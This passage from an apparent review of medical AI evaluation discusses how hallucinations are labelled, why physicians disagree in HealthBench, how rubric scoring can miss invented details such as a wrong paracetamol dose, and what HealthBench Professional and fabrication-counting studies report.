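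The 78% applies only to sections GPT-5 had flagged, so it does not mean most of MedExpert's "correct" labels are wrong. MedExpert's clinicians looked for errors that could cause clinical harm, while the adjudicators used a broader definition. The adjudicators were also general practitioners, who in effect overruled specialists in prenatal care and mental health. Cecil and Freedman say the result is not an audit of MedExpert under its own rules.

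*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in short news summaries, where checking requires the source article but no medical knowledge. The researchers asked a model to suggest as many possible errors as it could, then rejected the bad suggestions by hand. This raised the number of recorded errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier labellers had called consistent with the article, 128 contained errors. The researchers dropped 181 examples because they could not decide whether a suggested error was real.

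In their tests, model judges also missed support errors, often passing statements that were true but absent from the article, apparently because the statements matched what the models had learned in training. The judges also raised false alarms about details that a summary had merely left out, despite instructions to check only what the summary contained.

### Experts, laypeople and models on one test

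In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave the same detection task to medically trained people, laypeople and models. They took 2,077 health questions with expert answers from three existing collections. For about three-quarters of the questions, they had GPT-3.5 write a plausible answer that deliberately contradicted established facts, contradicted itself or strayed from the question. Thirty people with a degree in health or medicine and thirty without one judged a sample of 500 answers, with three people from each group judging each answer.

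The researchers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for faulty answers and the F1 for sound ones. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Evaluator | HealthQA (questions by medical experts) | LiveQA (consumers' health questions) | MedicationQA (consumers' questions on drugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medically trained people | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
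| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faulty and non-faulty answers, which matters here because about 74% of the answers are faulty. Someone who called every answer faulty would be right about 74% of the time, well above GPT-4's 55 to 57%, but would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

Medical training clearly helped on this test, whereas in MDHJudgments a model judge found far more errors than any group of people. One likely reason is that GPT-4 is several generations behind GPT-5. The errors also differ. GPT-3.5 often built a whole answer around a falsehood, such as the claim that pneumonia mainly comes from long exposure to cold. A trained reader will spot that more easily than one wrong phrase in a page of sound advice.

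The MedHalu figures have problems too. In one example, the faulty answer to a question about a broken eardrum is a warning to be very careful because hydrogen peroxide can damage you, which is unhelpful but not a fabrication. Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts' labels and the intended ones, which is hard to reconcile with the same experts' accuracy of 59 to 81% when detecting errors.

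They then asked the experts to explain their verdicts and added the explanations to the models' prompts. GPT-4's macro-F1 rose by 5 to 7 points on each collection. The gain may overstate what a model can learn from experts, because an explanation of why an answer is wrong can reveal the verdict. The method also saves no expert time if a specialist has to read each answer first.

### Checking notes against a transcript

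Labelling is simpler when the labeller has everything the model was supposed to use. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared GPT-4's notes of primary care consultations with the transcripts. Most of the consultations were mock ones recorded for research, and no other model was tested. The fifty doctors were trained first and, in later rounds, also had to pass a quiz. Two doctors checked each note on a screen that highlighted the closest matching sentences in the transcript, and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled any disagreements.

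The team ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors classed 84 of these hallucinations (about one for every five notes) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The doctors also marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as relevant but missing from the notes, and classed 286 of those omissions as major.

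The 1.47% is an average over good and bad prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts, and its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. One of the best prompts produced one major hallucination in 25 notes, compared with four under an earlier prompt. Those counts are too small to measure an improvement precisely, but the team could use the labels to rule out the fact-extraction step. In another experiment, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions.

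Asgari and colleagues did not use a model judge to look for errors that both doctors missed, so the true error rate could be higher. Two readers with a transcript probably miss fewer errors than one reader of open-ended medical advice, but the study did not measure this. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving.

### A labelling procedure and its cost

Adding more people is an expensive way to find more errors. If each labeller finds 21% of errors and their misses are independent, two together find 1 − 0.79² ≈ 38%, and it takes seven to pass 80%. Real labellers probably overlook many of the same errors, so even seven may be too few. GPT-5 alone found 71%, though it missed many errors that people caught. The evidence favours combining the two in roughly this order:

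1. Write down whether false references, omissions and misplaced confidence count as errors, and give the same rules to labellers, model judges and adjudicators.
2. Have at least two people label each answer section by section, and require them to consult sources.
3. Run one or more model judges separately, with instructions to flag anything doubtful. People can remove false alarms later, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues did.
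4. Pool every section that any person or model flagged, and add a random sample of those that nobody did.
5. Ask adjudicators for a verdict before they see any comments and again afterwards, and keep both. Send questions that a search can settle to fact-checkers, and those that need clinical judgement to specialists in the field.
6. Publish the individual verdicts, including the splits, with the final labels.

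No study cited here tested this whole sequence. Cecil and Freedman's procedure came closest, but it lacked the random sample and used different rules for labellers and adjudicators.

Paying specialists to adjudicate is likely to be the largest expense. Cecil and Freedman paid medical experts $130 an hour and fact-checkers $30. If a medical expert needs five minutes per section, judging each of the 834 disputed sections once would take about 70 hours and cost about $9,000. Judging all 2,161 sections with claims would take 180 hours and cost about $23,400. Fact-checkers could judge the disputed sections for about $4,200, even if they needed twice as long per section.

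The other two medical projects paid much less. Asgari and colleagues gave doctors £5 a note, so two readings of 450 notes cost £4,500, not counting the senior clinicians' time. Agarwal and colleagues paid $18 an hour and had each person judge 50 answers in two hours, or 2.4 minutes per answer. Three verdicts on each of 500 answers cost $1,080, but that pace left little time to look anything up.

In MDHJudgments, having medical experts check a random sample of 200 undisputed sections would add about 17 hours of their time, or $2,200. If they found errors in 10 of the 200, one could estimate that about 66 of the 1,327 undisputed sections contain errors, in addition to the 692 they had already confirmed.

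## Why specialists disagree about the same answer

The medical experts who adjudicated MDHJudgments agreed little more than chance would predict, but someone had already questioned most of the sections they saw. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement in a much larger set of judgements. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, in which physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion. The data contain 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

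### Physician, criterion or case

Some physicians may be stricter than others, some criteria may be harder to meet, and some answers may be hard to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in the labels comes from each source. The physician accounts for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% is specific to the individual case.

Strict or lenient graders are a minor cause of disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being graded affects whether an answer passes, but it explains just 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Medical specialty also made little difference. A program that predicted disagreement from features such as answer length scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

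To measure disagreement on a single case, Borgohain and Mariathas use the share of pairs of graders who gave different verdicts. If *n* physicians grade a case, and *p* of them pass it and *f* fail it, the share is

*D* = 2*pf* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

When three graders split 2–1, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so *D* = (2 × 2 × 1)/(3 × 2) = 2/3. A 1–1 split gives 1, and a 3–2 split gives 0.6. Counting cases only as "split" or "unanimous" would treat all three alike.

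This measure also helps interpret the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute it to two kinds of noise: physicians react differently to particular cases, and the same physician might decide differently on another day. But their model has no separate term for the case, so if one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, that difference also counts toward the 81.8%, even when every physician agrees about both answers. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half of *D*. The average *D* is about 0.22, so the variance within a case is about 0.11, out of a total of about 0.18. Disagreement over the same case therefore makes up roughly 60% of the variation in labels, which is well below 81.8% but still far more than the physician's general strictness explains.

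### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Physicians might disagree most where medicine itself is unsettled. HealthBench can be used to check this because physicians had separately sorted some of its questions by the kind of uncertainty they involve. The last column gives odds relative to questions with no uncertainty.

| Kind of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement |
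|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

True medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement, although the margin of error (0.82 to 1.25) does not rule out a modest one. This is possibly because physicians who agree that the evidence is unsettled can also agree that a good answer should include that caveat. When the question leaves out details such as the patient's age or history, each grader has to assume them. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) described the result: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

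These categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases with missing context, so the category is a poor guide to which cases they will disagree on. Supplying the missing context could still be worthwhile. If disagreement on those cases fell to 13.2%, the rate across all three groups would drop from about 19% to 13%. That assumes missing context causes the disagreement, which nobody has tested by adding the context and asking again. The questions may also differ in other ways, such as the criteria physicians applied.

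Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split most on borderline answers and disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was close to unanimous. This finding is partly circular, because they measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it. A weaker relationship, explaining about 3% of the variation, remained after a check meant to remove the overlap. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers, makes "borderline" more concrete. Many difficult answers were broadly plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug. A criterion that states whether an implied warning counts would probably settle some of these disputes.

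### How agreement changes with the task

Agreement is highest when someone has already established the right answer. In one of the Arabic datasets that Alansari and colleagues used, two annotators checked about 14,000 answers from 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence. In the other, domain experts checked the answer key before two trained research assistants did the labelling. The specialists' knowledge went into the key, so the near-perfect agreement in these projects shows that people applied the key consistently, but the key could still be wrong.

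Agreement falls as the task requires more interpretation. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists answered questions from the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Some questions needed a single entry, while others required applying clinical criteria to documents from several years. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cancer treatment cases under fixed definitions. One matched the reference label in all 50 cases and the other in 34. In some of the disputed cases, the second oncologist accepted the molecular evidence, while the first wanted to know about the patient's fitness and earlier treatment. The second may have been following preferred clinical practice instead of the strict definitions, so these mismatches are not necessarily mistakes.

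Value judgements produce the most disagreement. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as admitting a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Eight physicians tagged whether each option promoted, violated or was neutral towards each of four values, including the patient's autonomy, and another 25 chose between the options. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight five-point scales.

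| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Check Arabic answers against a verified key | kappa 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Decide whether an Arabic answer contains a hallucination | kappa 0.92 |
| Name the precise type of hallucination | kappa 0.80 |
| Find a single fact in a myeloma patient's record | kappa 0.69 |
| Combine evidence from across the record | kappa 0.57 |
| Label cancer treatment cases under fixed definitions | kappa 0.55 |
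| Tag the values that a clinical choice promotes | 59% of pairs, alpha 0.53 |
| Choose between two reasonable options | kappa 0.24 |
| Rate replies about mental health | intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |

The intraclass correlation in the last row is the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. These measures are not interchangeable, and a low value can have a harmless cause. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three senior law students check whether a model's analysis of a human rights case contained each of four required steps. The students agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14 because almost every step was present.

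The psychiatrists' disagreement was real. One of them gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for being clear about the chatbot's limits. In 163 of the 170 cases where a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave a 2. The individual rater had a much larger effect here than the 2.4% in HealthBench, probably partly because HealthBench raters judge whether an answer meets a specific criterion, whereas a five-point scale leaves each rater to decide how good a reply must be to earn each score. With only three raters, one rater's unusual standard also has a large effect.

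### What a model judge's agreement proves

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as a model judge to apply the physicians' criteria. The judge's grades have a macro-F1 of 0.709 when compared with the physicians' labels. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 gradings and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. By this measure, the model agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with one another.

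Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physician disagreement, rather than a weakness of the model, limits the score. When two physicians disagree, any verdict contradicts one of them, so no judge can reach 1. However, the ceiling seems to be well above GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709. Suppose two physicians grade every case, disagree on 22.5% of cases, and pass 77% of answers overall. A judge that matched every unanimous verdict would then have a macro-F1 between about 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it ruled on the other cases. Under the same assumptions, one physician scored against another would get 0.68, very close to what Agnoli and colleagues observed. GPT-4.1 therefore matches a typical physician, but it must also contradict some verdicts on which both physicians agreed.

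Even when an AI system makes errors about as often as experts disagree, its errors can be more serious. When Moll and colleagues tested a system on the myeloma questions, it made errors on 57 of 469 (12.2%), while the oncologists had disagreed in substance on 64 (13.6%). A senior haematologist judged 33 of the system's errors clinically significant, compared with only 12 of the disagreements between oncologists. The same person made both sets of judgements, which could have introduced bias, but an independent oncologist who re-sorted a sample of the system's divergent answers largely agreed with the haematologist.

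Agreement between several model judges is weak evidence too. Raina and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to score how thorough each legal analysis was. The three models agreed with one another much more (alpha 0.41) than the law students did (0.09), but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that "reliability is not validity". The students' scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation hard for any judge to achieve. The models share a standard, but this result doesn't establish that it is worse than the students'.

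Model judges can also fail where a web search does not settle the question. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) asked models for Persian idioms and had native speakers with expertise in figurative language decide which were real. Two model judges with web search labelled the same outputs. Their agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.06 to 0.60, and GPT-4.1 often mistook an invented idiom for a real one with the wrong meaning.

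Running a model repeatedly is unlikely to reveal which cases specialists disagree about. Chandak and colleagues gave each dilemma to each of 12 models ten times. Most models made the same recommendation nearly every time, and how much a model's answers varied had almost no relation to how divided the physicians were.

### Ways to reduce disagreement

The evidence is strongest for supplying missing context, but doing so can change what a test measures. Some HealthBench questions check whether a chatbot asks for details the user left out, so including a complete history would defeat their purpose. For those questions, the test's designers could instead tell graders what to assume about the patient.

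Requiring evidence seems to help most when reviewers share the same sources. The fact-checkers in MDHJudgments searched separately and often disagreed, while Alansari and colleagues' annotators shared a key and rarely disagreed, though the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Even when reviewers disagree, quoting their sources lets a third person see why.

Adjudication works well when most disputes are superficial. In the myeloma project, two oncologists agreed on 326 of 500 questions, and the senior haematologist resolved another 143. The team dropped the remaining 31, which may have removed some of the hardest questions. Of the 143 resolved disputes, 56 involved interchangeable answers, 52 were clinically insignificant, and only 12 were clinically significant. The reference labels still contained mistakes. The AI system's answer differed from the label in 115 cases. The haematologist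 found that the label was wrong in 11 of these and that both answers were defensible in 39.

The alternative is to record every grader's verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because a single "correct" label doesn't show whether a model made a mistake or sided with a minority of physicians. This approach requires more graders than most projects use, and 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had only two. If 80% of physicians would pass an answer, two chosen at random will still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the case will usually look settled.

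### Whether experts should have to agree

Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication would create a false consensus about mental health replies. Their three psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes practising with the scales together, but in interviews afterwards each described a different priority. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and another whether it would lead the person to seek help. The third stressed cultural context and wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, a score that neither psychiatrist chose. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which mistakes a model trained on the scores will make. They recommend that experts declare their approach before rating, and that developers add human oversight where experts disagree most. The most disputed topics included hallucinations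 and suicidal thoughts, although disagreement on these was only about 0.14 points greater, on a five-point scale, than on the least disputed topic.

The argument for treating disagreement as noise is that experts are inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. Clinical philosophy can't easily explain why a pathologist would contradict their own earlier reading. Showing experts some answers twice would help separate stable views from chance, but neither the HealthBench physicians nor the psychiatrists rated anything a second time.

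Disputes about fabrications are often worth settling. A cited paper either exists or it doesn't, so if two reviewers disagree about that, one of them is wrong. Deciding whether a source supports a claim can take more judgement, but reviewers can at least argue over the same text. There is no comparable test for whether a reply to a suicidal person is warm enough. Where experts still disagree after seeing the same evidence, benchmark developers can publish each model's score under each expert's labels, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on whose judgement they accept.

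## Medical tests scored against criteria written by physicians

The physician judgements that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed come from HealthBench, a test for chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025. For each question, physicians write a rubric listing what a good reply should and should not contain, and a model judge checks the chatbot's reply against it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations.

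### From a conversation to a score

In HealthBench, each conversation ends with a user message, and the chatbot writes the next reply. Physicians write criteria for that conversation and assign each one between −10 and +10 points. A reply gains points for helpful content and loses them for misinformation or harmful advice. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, including one about emergency referrals.

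Each criterion has to make sense on its own, because the judge grades them one at a time. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, and sent GPT-4.1 a separate request for every criterion. The median summary had 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. For *PanCanBench* (2026), a similar test on pancreatic cancer, designers write each criterion as a complete sentence, avoid partial credit, and try the rubric on several AI-generated answers to see whether it is clear.

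Let *w*ⱼ be the points for criterion *j*, and let *z*ⱼ be 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score for the reply is

*S* = Σ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ / Σ max(*w*ⱼ, 0).

A reply's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including the negative ones, divided by the total positive points available. A reply scores 1 if it contains everything the physicians wanted and nothing they warned against, and a harmful reply can score below zero.

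The test score is the average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) applies the limit only to the average, but *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) applies it to each reply first. This difference matters for safety because, under the second method, a harmful reply scores no lower than a useless one. For replies scoring 0.6 and −0.4, the first method gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.3.

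Every conversation in HealthBench has equal weight, so rare topics barely affect the average score. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identifies 332 mental health conversations in the benchmark. Based on the percentages it reports, about 89 of them concern postpartum depression, 15 a suicidal crisis, 5 eating disorders and 3 psychosis. If a model's scores on all three psychosis conversations fell from perfect to zero, its average would drop by 0.06 points out of 100.

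### An invented dose that costs nothing

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a fever in a 14 kg child. One reply recommends 210 mg of paracetamol per dose, which is within the usual range. A second reply is identical except that it recommends 2,100 mg, a figure the model made up.

| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +8 | Met | Met |
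| Says that paracetamol can ease discomfort | +5 | Met | Met |
| Advises giving the child fluids | +4 | Met | Met |
| Asks about other illnesses and medicines | +3 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Not met | Not met |

Both replies score (8 + 5 + 4)/20 = 0.85. The judge may well be able to recognise a tenfold overdose, but none of the five criteria covers the dose. If the physicians had added the criterion "recommends more than the safe dose of paracetamol", worth −10 points, the second reply would have scored (17 − 10)/20 = 0.35. But they would have had to foresee this error, and a model can get many other details wrong.

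Farrow and colleagues tested whether a clinical error lowers an answer's rubric score. OpenAI's o3 model answered questions from HealthBench and two other rubric tests, and another model planted a single clinical error in a copy of each answer without using the rubric. In all three tests, the original and the altered version most often received the same score, and in some pairs the altered version scored higher.

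They give each pair 1 if the original scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the altered version scores higher, then average the results. A rubric that did not distinguish between the versions would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, so the share of pairs in which the original scored higher was only about 20 percentage points above the share in which the altered version did (2 × 0.599 − 1 ≈ 0.20). HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer test for clinical work, was close to 0.5. It has an average of 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in HealthBench, so its criteria are less likely to cover the fact that changed.

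On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher than the version with an error in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Rubrics often covered foreseeable mistakes, such as telling a patient to wait when the symptoms need attention. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, even though the clinicians who reviewed examples all agreed that these could change a patient's care.

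Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 pairs with two other models, and ties were still the most common result, so a better judge would not solve this problem. Specific criteria helped more. In a separate experiment, the researchers used rubrics that a model had written with access to facts about the correct answer. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the score on the hardest errors fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs.

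They also tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each type of error, caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but the judge also rejected genuine studies, particularly ones published after its training data ended. The second was to check each claim in an answer by web search. On 380 pairs with tied scores, this flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but also claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those flags may be correct.

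These results show that a model can fabricate a clinically important detail without losing points on HealthBench. They don't show how many fabrications HealthBench misses in practice, because planted errors may differ from the ones models make unprompted.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified US physicians, pharmacists and some other health professionals. The test covers consultations about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. It consists of conversations physicians had with the chatbot, of a kind that other physicians might have in a working day, and rubrics that physicians wrote for each conversation.

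OpenAI selected 525 conversations from 15,079 candidates. At least three physicians reviewed each conversation over three rounds. About a third of the conversations come from red teaming, in which physicians deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

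This selection leaves room for future models to improve, but it makes the score a poor estimate of everyday performance. Suppose a tenth of the candidate conversations are hard, and a model averages 0.3 on those and 0.8 on the rest. It would average 0.75 across all the candidates, but only 0.625 on a test in which 35% of the conversations are hard.

These were the scores at launch, out of 100:

| Who or what wrote the replies | Score | Difference from physicians |
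|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians answered tasks in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access. They scored 43.7, but a short, correct reply can lose most of the points by leaving things out, so the score does not mean that more than half of what they wrote was wrong. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a longer reply can meet more criteria just by covering more ground, but the adjusted score still does not measure accuracy.

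The 10.9-point gap between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the base model is also hard to interpret, because the testing set-up can change scores by several points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested a medical system that their company, TietAI, built on Google's Gemini models. They point out that 115 of the 525 conversations contain a follow-up question, such as a request to put the earlier answer in a table. OpenAI's reference test program sends the system only the user's last message, so the system might have to produce a table without knowing the subject. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco sent the whole conversation, their system's score rose from 52.2 to 58.5 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 61.0 to 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

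In the same figures, Gemini gave the system 7.5 to 8.8 points more than GPT-5 did when each acted as judge. The final version scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, nominally ahead of ChatGPT for Clinicians, but Cruz and Rey-Blanco acknowledge the lead is within the margin of error. They also don't know whether OpenAI gave its own product whole conversations when testing it.

Judges also differ in how well they match physicians. GPT-4.1 agrees with the HealthBench labels at least as well as a typical physician, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees slightly less than the average physician (0.62 against 0.65). A team that replaces the judge therefore needs to check the new one against physicians' labels before comparing its scores with published ones.

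### Newer models

*InclusionMed* (2026), published in November, compares 22 models on several medical tests. It omits the original HealthBench because that test no longer separated the models well enough, but includes HealthBench Professional, with each task run eight times per model. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 55.4 on conditions that affect several body systems to 72.6 on the reproductive system. Its overall score must lie between those two figures, above the 48.1 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 in April, although differences in set-up make the comparison inexact.

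*InclusionMed* also breaks the results down by what each criterion checks. These are the shares of available points that its ten highest-ranked models earned, before any adjustment for length:

| What the criteria check | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 65.1% | 72.4% | 77.4% |
| Medical safety | 59.4% | 72.6% | 81.7% |
| Asking for missing information | 55.2% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
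| Adapting to the setting and resources | 69.6% | 79.7% | 85.9% |

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, missed more than a fifth of the points for medical accuracy. This is not a fabrication rate, because models also lose points for other failures. If a criterion requires the reply to state the correct first-line drug, a model can fail by inventing a drug, naming an outdated one or naming none. Only the first is a fabrication, but all three lose the same number of points. A model can also earn every point for accuracy and still invent something else, as the paracetamol example shows.

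### OpenAI's review before release

Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI also had physicians judge its replies directly. According to the company, as quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, physician advisers tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work, and physicians rated 99.6% of the responses as safe and accurate.

This is compatible with a score of 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The advisers' conversations came from ordinary work, while OpenAI chose many of the test's conversations for their difficulty. The test also awards points for everything a reply should include, whereas the advisers judged whether a reply was safe and accurate, which is more relevant to fabrication.

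If each conversation counts once, the remaining 0.4% is about 28 conversations. Because 99.6% is rounded, the actual number could be from 25 to 31. At that rate, a clinician who asks ten questions a day would get an unsafe or inaccurate reply, as judged by physicians, about once every 25 working days.

The true number is probably higher, because readers report only the errors they notice. In Cecil and Freedman's data, a single labeller found about 21% of the faulty sections, and the medical professionals found only 12%. If one adviser read each conversation and noticed faulty replies at those rates, the total would be 28/0.21 ≈ 133 conversations (1.9%) or 28/0.12 ≈ 233 (3.4%).

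These results illustrate the problem but are not estimates for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Cecil and Freedman counted minor faults, worked with older models and had planted errors in some answers. An adviser who asks about a real case may also read the reply more carefully than a paid labeller, or know the subject better. But clinicians often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and are then least likely to recognise an invented detail. OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by having a second physician check a random sample of the approved replies against sources.

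OpenAI also tested citations on 355 examples. Three physicians independently specified the correct sources for each one, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human physicians did. This test measures how well the system finds the sources experts expect, but not how often it cites a paper that does not exist or does not support the claim. For example, if the physicians expect two papers and a reply cites both plus one that the model invented, the reply has found every expected source even though a third of its citations are fabricated.

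OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, looking for problems such as missing context and excessive confidence. The company says it turns their feedback into rubrics and other evaluation criteria.

OpenAI uses a different measure for errors in actual use. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports that automated monitors check health conversations for possible factual problems, and that the share of responses they flagged fell by 71% over two months. This share is closer to a measure of fabrication than a rubric score is, because the monitors can flag a claim that no physician anticipated. But a relative fall is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a drop from 10% to 2.9% and a drop from 1% to 0.29% are both 71%. The monitors may also miss some errors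 and flag some correct statements.

### Evaluations that count fabrications

Researchers at a hospital in Suining, China, measured fabrication separately from quality (Jiang, Sun and Chen, 2026, *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*). In April 2026, they put 24 questions about acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas, to five chatbots, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two gastroenterologists rated the 120 answers without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements.

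The reviewers found a "clinical hallucination" in 16 of the 120 answers (13.3%). Seven answers (5.8%) posed some risk to patients, which they rated as low in every case. With so few answers, chance alone means the true hallucination rate could plausibly be from roughly 8% to 21%.

Jiang and colleagues' category covers more than fabrication. It includes invented clinical claims and unverifiable evidence, but also unjustified certainty and recommendations that conflict with guidelines. The number of answers containing an invention could therefore be well below 16. The reviewers could also have missed some inventions, since nobody looked for errors that both of them had overlooked.

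The 13.3% and OpenAI's 0.4% do not contradict each other. The pancreatitis study covers patients' questions and five general chatbots, and its reviewers had specific instructions to look for hallucinations. It is useful here mainly because it reports quality and hallucinations together. Grok 4.3 had the highest average scores on all four quality scales, but Jiang and colleagues warn that a high quality score does not show that an answer is accurate or safe.

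Two other evaluations from 2026 show that the fabrication rate depends strongly on the task. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) covers letters that ask an insurer to approve a treatment. The models received the full details of each case, and the researchers found no confirmed fabrications in 135 letters. They checked for invented drugs, trials, clinical values, diagnosis codes and insurer policies, but reviewed only five letters by hand in detail. They expect more errors when a patient's records are incomplete and the model has to fill the gaps.

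Reading prescriptions is much harder, because some entries are difficult to make out and others are blank. On *RxScribe Bench*, GPT-5.6 produced 1,771 fabrications, or 2.95 per run. Of these, 600 concerned medicines, or about one per run. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 5 fabricated the most and Muse Spark 1.2 the least.

Test designers can also include a check for invented facts in the scoring. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models that help a physician by searching a patient's records and questioning the patient. A model judge checks each reply on several items, sometimes including whether it contains invented facts. This check solves the problem in the paracetamol example because the judge no longer needs a criterion about the dose. However, a reply's score is the share of items it passes, and the researchers count it as successful if it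 reaches a threshold of 0.60 or 0.75. With four items, a reply that fails only the check for invented facts scores 0.75 and still counts as successful.

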